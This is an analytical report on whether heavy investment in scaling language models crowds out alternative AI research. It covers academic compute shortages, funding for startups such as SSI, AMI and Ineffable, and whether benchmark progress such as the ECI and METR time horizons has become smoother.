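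More recent counts suggest further concentration. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had five papers on large language models in 2022 and 447 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI, and reports that the range of topics in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022. Such measures may overstate narrowing. In the same study, health research also seemed to narrow sharply, but much of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases from the papers.

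A paper's topic is also a poor guide to whether its ideas are new, since a paper on language models may propose a new way to learn and one on medical scans may use a standard network. A topic can also lose share without losing researchers, because the field has grown so much. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, so a topic whose share halved would still have had 26% more papers in 2024.

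### Too few chips at universities

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics about the chips available to them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the survey's typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Four GPUs are enough for some good research, including the Tiny Recursive Model. But on four H100s, the hundred small trials behind SmolLM3 would take about ten months, and Moonshot's large test of Muon would take more than three years. An academic with four GPUs could therefore have invented Muon but could not have shown that it works in a large model.

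Researchers can rent chips even if their university owns none, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, but that doesn't help those who can't afford to. Public computing centres have not filled the gap. Brookings reports that academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and that in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. An American plan for shared research computing would cost $2.6 billion over six years, an amount that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together spent about every 27 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

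Some academics have access to much more computing power than others. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) describes an earlier analysis of 171,394 computer science papers by Ahmed and Wahed that found a growing divide between large firms and less prestigious universities.

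The most direct evidence of crowding out comes from interviews. Ahmed said many researchers had "abandoned certain research trajectories because they feel they cannot compete with industry", according to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, which quotes the Financial Times. However, his example was building large language models like GPT-4. An academic who gives that up has stopped trying to scale and may turn to cheaper, more unusual ideas. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that academics have often responded to a shortage of chips by developing ideas that later scale.

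### Where researchers go

Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. In the life sciences, the share was between 30% and 40% over the same period. Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors away from universities as in 2006.

Industry's share of new AI PhDs seems to have stopped rising. Stanford HAI reports that industry took 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 and universities took 32%. The number of new PhDs rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and Stanford HAI says that all of the growth went to academia while industry's share stayed flat. The last two claims can't both be exactly right, because with a flat share industry would have taken some of the growth, but neither implies that industry's share rose.

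A researcher who joins a company may also have more freedom to test ideas, especially expensive ones. The Transformer, for example, came from Google. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study of AI conference papers which found that industrial teams' papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. To show that high pay crowds out ideas, we would need to know what the same people would have worked on at a university, which we can't learn from hiring figures.

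### New ideas against mature systems

Suppose a new method is three times as efficient as the standard method originally was. If years of tuning have since made the standard method five times as efficient, the new one will be only 60% as efficient in a direct comparison. The new method might win easily after the same amount of tuning, but few people will spend years improving a method that loses its first test.

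Klinger and colleagues discuss a related problem that the researcher Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds partly because it suits the hardware available at the time. Many of deep learning's main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical at scale only in the 2010s, thanks partly to chips designed for video games. Deep learning's success then attracted money, data and software, which made it harder for other approaches to compete.

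The neglect of deep learning is good evidence that the field can overlook a powerful method for decades. It doesn't show that heavy spending makes the problem worse, because the neglect happened when AI had little money and computers were slow. Researchers can also overrate new ideas. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW properly, much of the reported advantage of newer optimisers disappeared.

### Predictable returns and Sutskever's case

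The best-known argument that scaling has crowded out research comes from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. In the first, people tried many things and looked for interesting results. GPT-3 and the scaling laws then gave everyone the same recipe: train a larger network with more data and compute. Sutskever said companies loved this because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas a manager who funds research has to tell people to go and come up with something. He said scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" until there were more companies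 than ideas.

A manager can have good reasons to choose scaling even when research has a higher expected return. Suppose $100 million spent on a larger model will almost certainly produce something worth $150 million. The same sum could pay for ten unusual projects, each with a 2% chance of being worth $1.5 billion. The projects are worth $300 million on average, but there is an 82% chance that all ten will fail. Competitors may also copy any that succeed. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which firms compete in the lines of research that pay soonest and neglect others with larger long-term benefits.

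Sutskever thinks scaling is reaching its limits. The supply of text for pretraining is finite, and he doubts that 100 times more scale would transform what AI can do. His main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed to see and move well. But it can't have prepared people for mathematics or programming, so Sutskever suspects that people have a better way of learning, which AI researchers could find.

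Sutskever also thinks that finding a new idea may not take the largest computers. AlexNet used two GPUs, and by his account no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he guessed were worth about two modern ones. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and that OpenAI was spending more on experiments each year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that the big labs divide their research compute among many products and kinds of data, and that researchers can show a truly different approach works without running the largest possible test.

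The argument is plausible but hard to check. Sutskever would not describe his own idea for better learning because, he said, "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He also has an interest in the conclusion, since SSI depends on a different approach being better. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", though they would keep improving. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. METR found that Anthropic's research sped up over the following year, which is no sign of a stall but doesn't show whether something important is missing.

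### What large data centres make possible

Spending on data centres can support new methods as well as current ones. The same GPUs can train a Transformer, an LSTM or something nobody has thought of yet, as long as the method breaks down into calculations that the chips do well. Because the machines are already there, a new idea that passes its early tests can spread much faster than deep learning did. Ideas that need a very different kind of chip don't have this advantage.

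More compute also lets labs run more experiments. Denain and Wu found that most of the labs' research compute goes to work other than final training runs. Sutskever describes the new age of research as a return to the old one "just with big computers". If his guess about the Transformer's GPUs is right, an academic with four modern GPUs has more computing power than the largest experiment in the Transformer paper used. The boom may have made it harder for academics to compete with companies, but easier to test new ideas of the kind the Transformer once was.

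Large labs may also be exploring ideas that they don't publish. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. They are more likely to be keeping good ideas secret, as OpenAI did with the method behind o1, than to have run out of them in two years. If so, published papers make the field look narrower than it is. Sutskever's own idea, for example, wouldn't appear in any count of topics.

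### The bitter lesson

Scaling may also have displaced other approaches because it works better. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research support this view. He observes that researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, so they try to build human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and more general methods that can use a lot of it eventually outperform these systems.

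Sutton gives four examples. In chess, most researchers wanted programs based on how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of moves. About 20 years later, programs that used search and learned from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn what to look for replaced programs in which researchers had specified edges and shapes.

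Researchers put a lot of effort into approaches based on human knowledge. Sutton describes the early efforts in Go as enormous, and thinks much of the work on human knowledge wasted researchers' time. He believes this work crowded out methods that could use more computation, rather than the reverse, because it took time researchers could have spent on those methods.

However, Sutton recommends search and learning in general, not scaling whatever method is currently popular. He wants researchers to find methods that can discover things for themselves. A new learning method that needs much less data would fit his advice, provided it kept improving with more compute. His examples count against alternatives that rely on built-in human knowledge, but they provide little evidence about the kind of idea Sutskever is looking for.

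### Unexplored, or tried and abandoned?

An idea that nobody uses may be unexplored, or researchers may have tested it properly and found that it doesn't work. Or someone may have tried it but run out of chips or money before getting a clear answer. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know who tried the idea, at what scale, how well they tuned it and why they stopped.

| Evidence | Sign that an idea is unexplored | Sign that people tried it fairly and gave up | How much exists |
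|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' records of failed experiments | Few trials, all small | Well-tuned trials at several scales | Frontier labs keep almost all of it private |
| New tests of old methods | The old method does well with modern chips and tuning | It still loses, or falls further behind | A few good studies |
| Interviews with people who changed direction | They ran out of money or chips | Their results were poor | Some, mostly about universities |
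| Extra compute for researchers chosen by lottery | They find useful methods that others missed | They find little | Probably none |

The new tests mostly favour the methods that became dominant. The LSTM's growing disadvantage at larger scales, for example, suggests that researchers were right to stop using it for language. But these tests cover only methods that were already well known, so they can't include ideas that nobody has written down and probably miss those that only a frontier lab has tried.

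A lottery would be the best test of whether a lack of chips is holding back good ideas. Canada's platform has been unable to meet most of the demand for its GPUs. If it assigned some GPUs at random among applicants with sound proposals and tracked both the winners and the losers, it could measure how many ideas the losers dropped and whether similar ideas worked when winners pursued them.

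## Who funds approaches other than scaling language models?

Venture capital firms and large technology companies provide most of the known funding for alternatives to scaling language models. Nine companies pursuing such alternatives have raised roughly $13 billion to $17 billion. About two-thirds of that went to Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's lab, which has not revealed its method.

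Some of these companies change the structure of the model. Others change what it learns from or the hardware it runs on. A new lab can also compete with the older labs without changing any of these.

### A different structure

A language model predicts the next token, and a video generator predicts the pixels of the next frame. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), thinks these are the wrong targets for learning about the physical world. AMI argues in its founding statement, which Conffab reposted, that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. Nobody can foresee how every leaf on a tree will move, so training a model to predict this wastes effort on details that don't matter.

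LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what will happen. The robotics paper *Juno* (2026) describes a version with two networks. An encoder, f, turns an observation, o, into a list of numbers, z. A predictor, g, takes that list and the robot's action, a, and estimates the next list. In simplified form:

z_t = f(o_t)

predicted z_(t+1) = g(z_t, a_t)

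Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the one the encoder produces from the real next observation. If a robot pushes a cup, the list might record where the cup is but not the reflections on it. To plan, the robot can run many possible actions through the predictor and choose those whose predicted lists are closest to the list for a picture of the goal. An encoder that gives the same list for every picture makes the prediction perfect but useless, so developers have to add something to keep the lists varied.

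Other companies stay closer to language models or depart from them in different ways. In its 2025 models, Liquid AI replaced most of the Transformer's attention layers, which let each token draw on all earlier ones, with layers that mix only neighbouring tokens and need less computation. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, has used evolutionary search to merge existing models into new ones. Ndea, which ARC-AGI's creator François Chollet co-founded in 2025, aims to use a neural network to guide a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

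### Different things to learn from

Sequoia is one of the main investors in Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab that wants to train AI without any human data. The lab's founder, David Silver, led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia's Huang and Lin describe a system that would learn everything, from basic movement to scientific discovery, from the results of its own actions, with no pretraining or imitation of people.

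Frontier labs also use reinforcement learning, but they start with a model trained on trillions of words. AlphaZero shows that a program can sometimes start without any training data. It started with only the rules of a game, made random moves at first and learned by playing against itself.

Games make this much easier than most problems. AlphaZero's opponent was always equally strong, so AlphaZero won about half of all decisive games at every level of skill and had successes to learn from at once. A program that tries to prove theorems with random steps would almost never succeed, so Ineffable needs a supply of tasks that start easy and get harder. Huang and Lin say its agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", but building that world could be as hard as building the agent.

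Several other companies train world models, which learn from images and video instead of text. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, says these models learn "the statistical structure of space and time" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). World Labs' system, Marble, creates three-dimensional scenes, and Odyssey's models simulate the physical world.

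Overworld, a newcomer, is also working on world models. Its founder, Louis Castricato, left Brown University after studying language models for more than seven years. He told O'Brien that the field had passed the point of "doing real fundamental LLM research" and that only applications were left. He is one researcher with a company to promote, but his view suggests that some people leave language model research because they think the easy gains there are gone.

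### Different hardware

Extropic is designing chips that use random electrical noise, which ordinary chips are built to suppress. Each of its basic circuits flips between 0 and 1, and a voltage sets the odds. If x is the combined push from neighbouring circuits, the chance of a 1 is

1/(1 + e^−x)

With no push, the chance is 50%. A push of 2 raises it to 88%, and a push of −2 lowers it to 12%. The pushes between circuits store what the model has learned. For example, if two neighbouring pixels usually match in the training pictures, their circuits push each other towards the same value. The circuits then settle into patterns that resemble those pictures.

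Extropic hopes to save energy by using the physics of a chip to do more of the calculation. A language model on a GPU instead multiplies large matrices to calculate the probability of each possible next token, and then picks one. Extropic's simulations in 2025 suggested that its design could match a GPU on a simple image test with about one ten-thousandth of the energy, though that is still far from a useful chatbot. Unconventional AI, which the chip and software entrepreneur Naveen Rao founded in 2025, hopes to save energy in a similar way.

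### New companies with familiar methods

Some new AI companies still build on existing approaches. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt open language models that other developers have trained. Tinker adds two thin matrices beside a large one and trains only the thin ones. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. This makes training much cheaper, but the model is still an ordinary Transformer.

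Thinking Machines released its first model in July 2026, a few months after a deal with Nvidia, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家, 2026). Counting Thinking Machines' $2 billion as funding for alternatives to scaling language models would be misleading.

SSI is much harder to classify. NeoFeed describes its work as a break with large language models, whereas Globes expected its first product to be a language model (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). Both could be right if SSI has found a new way to train one. NVIDIA (2026) says only that SSI has spent two years on "a new research direction".

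### How much they have raised

The table lists each company's known funding in billions of dollars. Some totals leave out small early rounds, and older figures may not include money raised since.

| Company | Main change | Raised | Latest round counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Not disclosed | 8–12 | July 2026 |
| World Labs | Learns from images and video | 1.2 | February 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learns from its own experience | 1.1 | April 2026 |
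| AMI | Predicts summaries instead of tokens or pixels | 1.0 | March 2026 |
| Unconventional AI | Hardware | 0.5 | December 2025 |
| Sakana AI | Merges existing models | 0.4 | November 2025 |
| Odyssey | Simulates the physical world | 0.3 | June 2026 |
| Liquid AI | Cheaper layers | 0.25 | December 2024 |
| Extropic | Hardware | 0.01 | December 2023 |
| Ndea | Searches for programs | Not disclosed | |
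| Total | | 13–17 | |

SSI's range is wide because reports of its funding differ. Nvidia invested in July 2026, and neither company disclosed the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. Before then, SSI had raised around $7 billion according to one article from the Israeli business site CTech, and more than $3 billion according to another. The Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (智东西, 2026) partly explains the difference. It says that two reported funding rounds, in 2024 and 2025, add up to $3 billion, while the data company PitchBook gives a total of $7 billion.

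These companies have raised a lot of money with very few employees. AMI was less than three months old and had about a dozen employees when it raised $1.03 billion (TechBriefly, 2026). Zhidongxi counted 33 people on SSI's LinkedIn page in July. If that count is right and Nvidia did invest $5 billion, that investment alone came to about $150 million per person. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI had no product or revenue, and its last known valuation was $32 billion.

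Investors will evidently fund unproven methods, at least when a famous scientist proposes them. Sutskever, LeCun, Silver and Li had all done celebrated work before they started their companies, so their success in raising money is weak evidence of whether an unknown researcher with an equally good idea could raise $1 million.

Many of the investors also profit from scaling. Nvidia backed AMI as well as SSI, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and its rival AMD joined Odyssey's €267 million round, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Nvidia saw some of SSI's secret research before investing, but it will also sell chips to SSI, so it has a reason to invest even if it is unsure about the research.

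### Is this a small amount?

The total equals 3% to 4% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent on capital expenditure in 2025. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, they spend that much in about a week.

This comparison makes alternatives look more neglected than they are, because testing an idea usually costs far less than serving hundreds of millions of users. If developing the Transformer cost $5 million, AMI's $1.03 billion would pay for about 200 projects of that size.

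Research spending is a fairer comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to spend about $44 billion on research in 2026. If the nine companies take three years to spend everything they have raised, they will spend $4 billion to $6 billion a year, or roughly a tenth as much. This leaves out alternatives developed inside the large labs, such as Google DeepMind's world model, Genie.

However, some of the money will pay for large amounts of compute. SSI says Nvidia's investment will let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. If SSI spent $5 billion renting chips at $2 an hour each, it could run about 285,000 for a year, which is a sixth of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, measured in H100s. Ineffable plans to use one of the largest groups of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips on Google Cloud, according to Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power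 Its Superintelligence Mission*. A system that learns by trial and error may need even more compute than one that starts from human text, because it has to discover what it could have learned from the text.

The sums are also relevant to Christiano's view that nobody could spend $1 billion on the decisive approach to AI before someone else had spent $100 million on it. Meta worked on JEPA for years before LeCun left, so AMI is not a clear exception. SSI could be one if its method works and no other lab has found it, because SSI has enough money to develop an idea a long way before competitors learn about it.

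### Public money

Governments provide much less, and only some of it is for alternatives. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £42 million programme, Scaling Compute, that aims to make AI hardware more than 1,000 times cheaper. The four technology companies spend £42 million in about 35 minutes. But ARIA pays for early work on new kinds of hardware, where a few million pounds can make a difference.

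Since January 2024, a pilot of the US National AI Research Resource has given researchers access to computers, data and models from government agencies and companies. A full version would cost $2.6 billion. The program could help researchers pursue alternatives to scaling language models, since a shortage of chips is one reason academics abandon ideas. However, it does not favor unusual methods, and researchers can also use it to study ordinary language models.

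Britain has also invested directly in Ineffable. Sovereign AI (2026), the government's investment programme, announced in August that it would invest alongside the state-owned British Business Bank, but did not give the sum. The programme also offers companies access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas. This support may persuade Ineffable to stay in Britain, but the company's idea probably wasn't short of funding. Four months earlier, Ineffable had closed Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major fundraising), according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026).

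### Results on shared tests

None of these companies is known to have used a different method to beat frontier language models on a widely used test. SSI has published nothing about its approach. Globes reported in August that a launch could be close, but none seems to have followed. By mid-November, AMI had announced no products, models or test results, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch.

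Researchers connected with AMI have published more. In October, they reported that a JEPA model with 109 million parameters had beaten Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times as large. But they used their own measure of how closely each model's internal representations matched those of vision models. FutureSearch also lists a robot planner that did well on a laboratory's own test and a paper that compared a new JEPA only with older ones.

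JEPA models are improving. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) tested planning with a robot arm, where the model receives a picture of the goal and has up to 100 steps to reach it. The new model succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the earlier V-JEPA 2.1. Giving the earlier model the new predictor raised its score to 58.3%. On tasks that involved placing an object, the new model succeeded 76.7% of the time, while the earlier one never did. Such large gains from design changes suggest that this approach still has easy improvements left. But they don't show that it is better than the mainstream approach, and the researchers built the test setup themselves.

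Approaches other than scaling language models have had some narrow wins on shared tests. VL-JEPA, which connects video with text, beat two standard systems, CLIP and SigLIP2, at classifying and finding videos, according to the newsletter *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*. With 1.6 billion parameters, it also roughly matched some larger vision-language models, but those were far from the frontier.

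Many robot controllers extend a vision-language model with several billion parameters so that it can choose actions. Others start from a model that generates images or video. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that, among controllers not first trained on other robot data, those built on image or video generators had the best previous results on LIBERO-Plus, a shared test. Predicting what the world will look like may therefore be a better starting point for robots than predicting text. But the video generators were also large pretrained models, so this is evidence for different training data rather than for small, cheap methods.

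Pretraining also still helps with harder scenes. LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns without a pretrained encoder, does well on simple control tasks but falls behind pretrained models in complex three-dimensional settings, according to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reviewed other work by LeCun's colleagues and concluded that the work supported the idea of predicting summaries but that current models were brittle.

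Meanwhile, mainstream models are getting better at physical tasks. FutureSearch reports that a version of Google's Gemini 4 scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about the physical world, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test. FutureSearch gives AMI a 15% chance of beating frontier language models on any recognised test before 2028.

### Have they had enough time?

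AMI and Ineffable have not yet produced a result comparable to AlphaGo or ChatGPT. DeepMind took more than five years from its founding to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and OpenAI took almost seven to release ChatGPT. AMI was about a year old in December 2026, and its leaders do not expect to have a product to sell for about five years. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has also called world models and language models complementary, so never beating chatbots on tests designed for them would not show that AMI had failed at its own aims.

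However, the ideas are older than the companies. LeCun set out the case for JEPA in 2022, while he led AI research at one of the world's richest technology companies. AlphaZero learned games from scratch in 2017, and nobody has yet made the same method work across the range of problems that Ineffable has in mind. Both ideas have had capable supporters, so their slow progress is evidence that they are harder to make work than the companies' founders hope. This evidence is weak, because neural networks took much longer to succeed.

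SSI will be easier to judge soon. It has had over two years to do research, which Sutskever now says is "worthy of scaling up". By the summer of 2027 it should have ten times as much compute as when Nvidia invested. If its method is much better than the usual one, that much compute should be enough to show it on a test that other labs also use, provided SSI is willing to publish the result.

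## Has AI progress become smoother as spending rose?

AI progress has probably become smoother since late 2024, but it is hard to tell whether spending is the reason. On broad measures, the two advances that stand out are GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in 2024. Since then, records have risen quickly but in small steps, and rival labs have usually matched each new record within a few months.

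Christiano argues that heavy spending uses up easy gains. If he is right, new models should exceed the existing trend by less as investment grows, and rivals should match each advance sooner because they are working on the same problems with similar budgets. If the jumps above trend grew instead, or one lab stayed ahead for years, that would count against his argument.

### Measuring a jump in years

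AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was improving by two units a year. A new invention now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years substantial and one of 100 years large. It does not score a result with fewer than two earlier results, because there is no trend for comparison.

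The same method works on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. On Epoch AI's fitted line, the best models without reasoning improved by about 6.4 points a year from GPT-4 until early 2025. The line predicts a score of 134.3 for mid-December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, but o1 scored 142.7. That is 8.4 points above the line, or about 1.3 years ahead of it.

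The size of the jump depends heavily on which trend it is measured against. In the 15 months from GPT-4 to June 2024, progress on the ECI was only 3.8 points, or about three points a year. At that rate, the 12.7-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 would have taken over four years. It took six months, which put it about 3.7 years ahead of the trend. Either figure is far below the roughly ten years Christiano estimated for AlphaZero in Go. But the ECI averages many tests, so a sudden advance on one of them barely moves it, whereas Go ratings measure a single skill.

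After o1, the index rose by about 14 points a year. No record-setting model up to June 2026 was more than 1.6 points above this trend line, a gap equal to six weeks of progress and too small to distinguish from error in the scores. Public models then made no further progress until at least mid-August, when the best was two points below the line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, which brought the index back close to the line, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

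### How long rivals take to catch up

GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead then changed 17 times, and the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Rivals catch up more slowly than these figures suggest, because some of the changes were a company replacing its own model. OpenAI set four records in a row between December 2025 and April 2026.

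A better measure is how long another company took to release a model that scored at least as high. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026, shows this delay for GPT-4 and every later model that raised the record by two points or more.

| Model | Released | Rise in record (points) | First rival to match it | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | Claude 3 Opus | 50 |
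| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 19 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | GPT-5.2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 2.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | Claude Fable 5 | 7 |

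Both predictions hold up fairly well here. The steps are smaller than in 2024, and no later lead came close to GPT-4's. But most of the change happened by early 2025, and the delays since then show only a weak downward trend, if any. The 31-week figure for o3 is misleading, because Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks.

By October 2026, the leading labs were nearly level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. The order depends on the subject. In Lee's comparison, Astra led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 scored three points higher than Astra in software engineering.

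Labs outside this leading group are further behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best models anyone can download have been about four months behind since January 2026, with an average gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, that gap would be nearly seven months. Such estimates can disagree because labs release models at irregular intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that comparing a model with the next one above or below it overstates or understates the gap, and compares fitted trends instead.

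### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

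METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, but the two figures are not directly comparable because METR has changed its tasks. In January 2026, for example, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and corrected or removed some old tasks. The new set changed the measured trend even though most of the models measured were the same.

| Period | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
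|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure combines new estimates with old ones for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The November rate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two most recent estimates in the right-hand column, so the headline figures do not show that progress sped up again during 2026.

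Individual jumps are even harder to measure. METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. At one doubling every 131 days, that is a jump of nearly three months. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the longest tasks. That range covers everything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to a jump of more than a year.

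The trend seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

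A steady rise in time horizons may still not mean a steady rise in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while another tenfold rise, to five hours, takes much more improvement. Leading models' horizons passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was.

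Time horizons are also most informative about work that a computer can check. METR's update included tasks that require judgment, and its staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Smooth progress on tests may be weak evidence of how smoothly AI is improving at such work.

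### Why test scores leap

Progress on some individual tests looks much less smooth. ARC-AGI-3 places AI systems in unfamiliar games without instructions. Frontier models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

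A score can leap like this while ability improves steadily. For each test in its index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's score to its overall ability. The curve is flat when almost every question is too hard, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. If each ECI point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.65, and ability rises steadily by 14 points a year, a model starting at 1% would score 3% after two months, 9% after four, 25% after six and 52% after eight.

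Long projects produce the same effect because one serious mistake can spoil the result. If a freelance job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 83% of the time, it completes about 2.5% of jobs. At 96% per step, it completes about 44%. Over 13 months, that improvement cuts the error rate per step to roughly a quarter, halving it about every six and a half months.

Whether progress appears to jump can depend on the scale used. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% about two months later. If the earlier trend is measured in percentage points, that gain would have taken a year, so it came about ten months early. In log-odds, which allow for the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores, it came less than three months early.

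ARC-AGI-3 has too short a history for this calculation, and its scores depend heavily on how people run the test. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points higher than with the standard setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the earlier Astra, which would make the newer model look like no advance. People also tend to design new tests around tasks that current models cannot do, so the first scores are close to zero and have much more room to rise than to fall.

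### Fast progress and sudden progress

Progress is discontinuous when a result is far above the trend, however steep the trend is. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year, but if it doubles regularly, progress is fast without being discontinuous.

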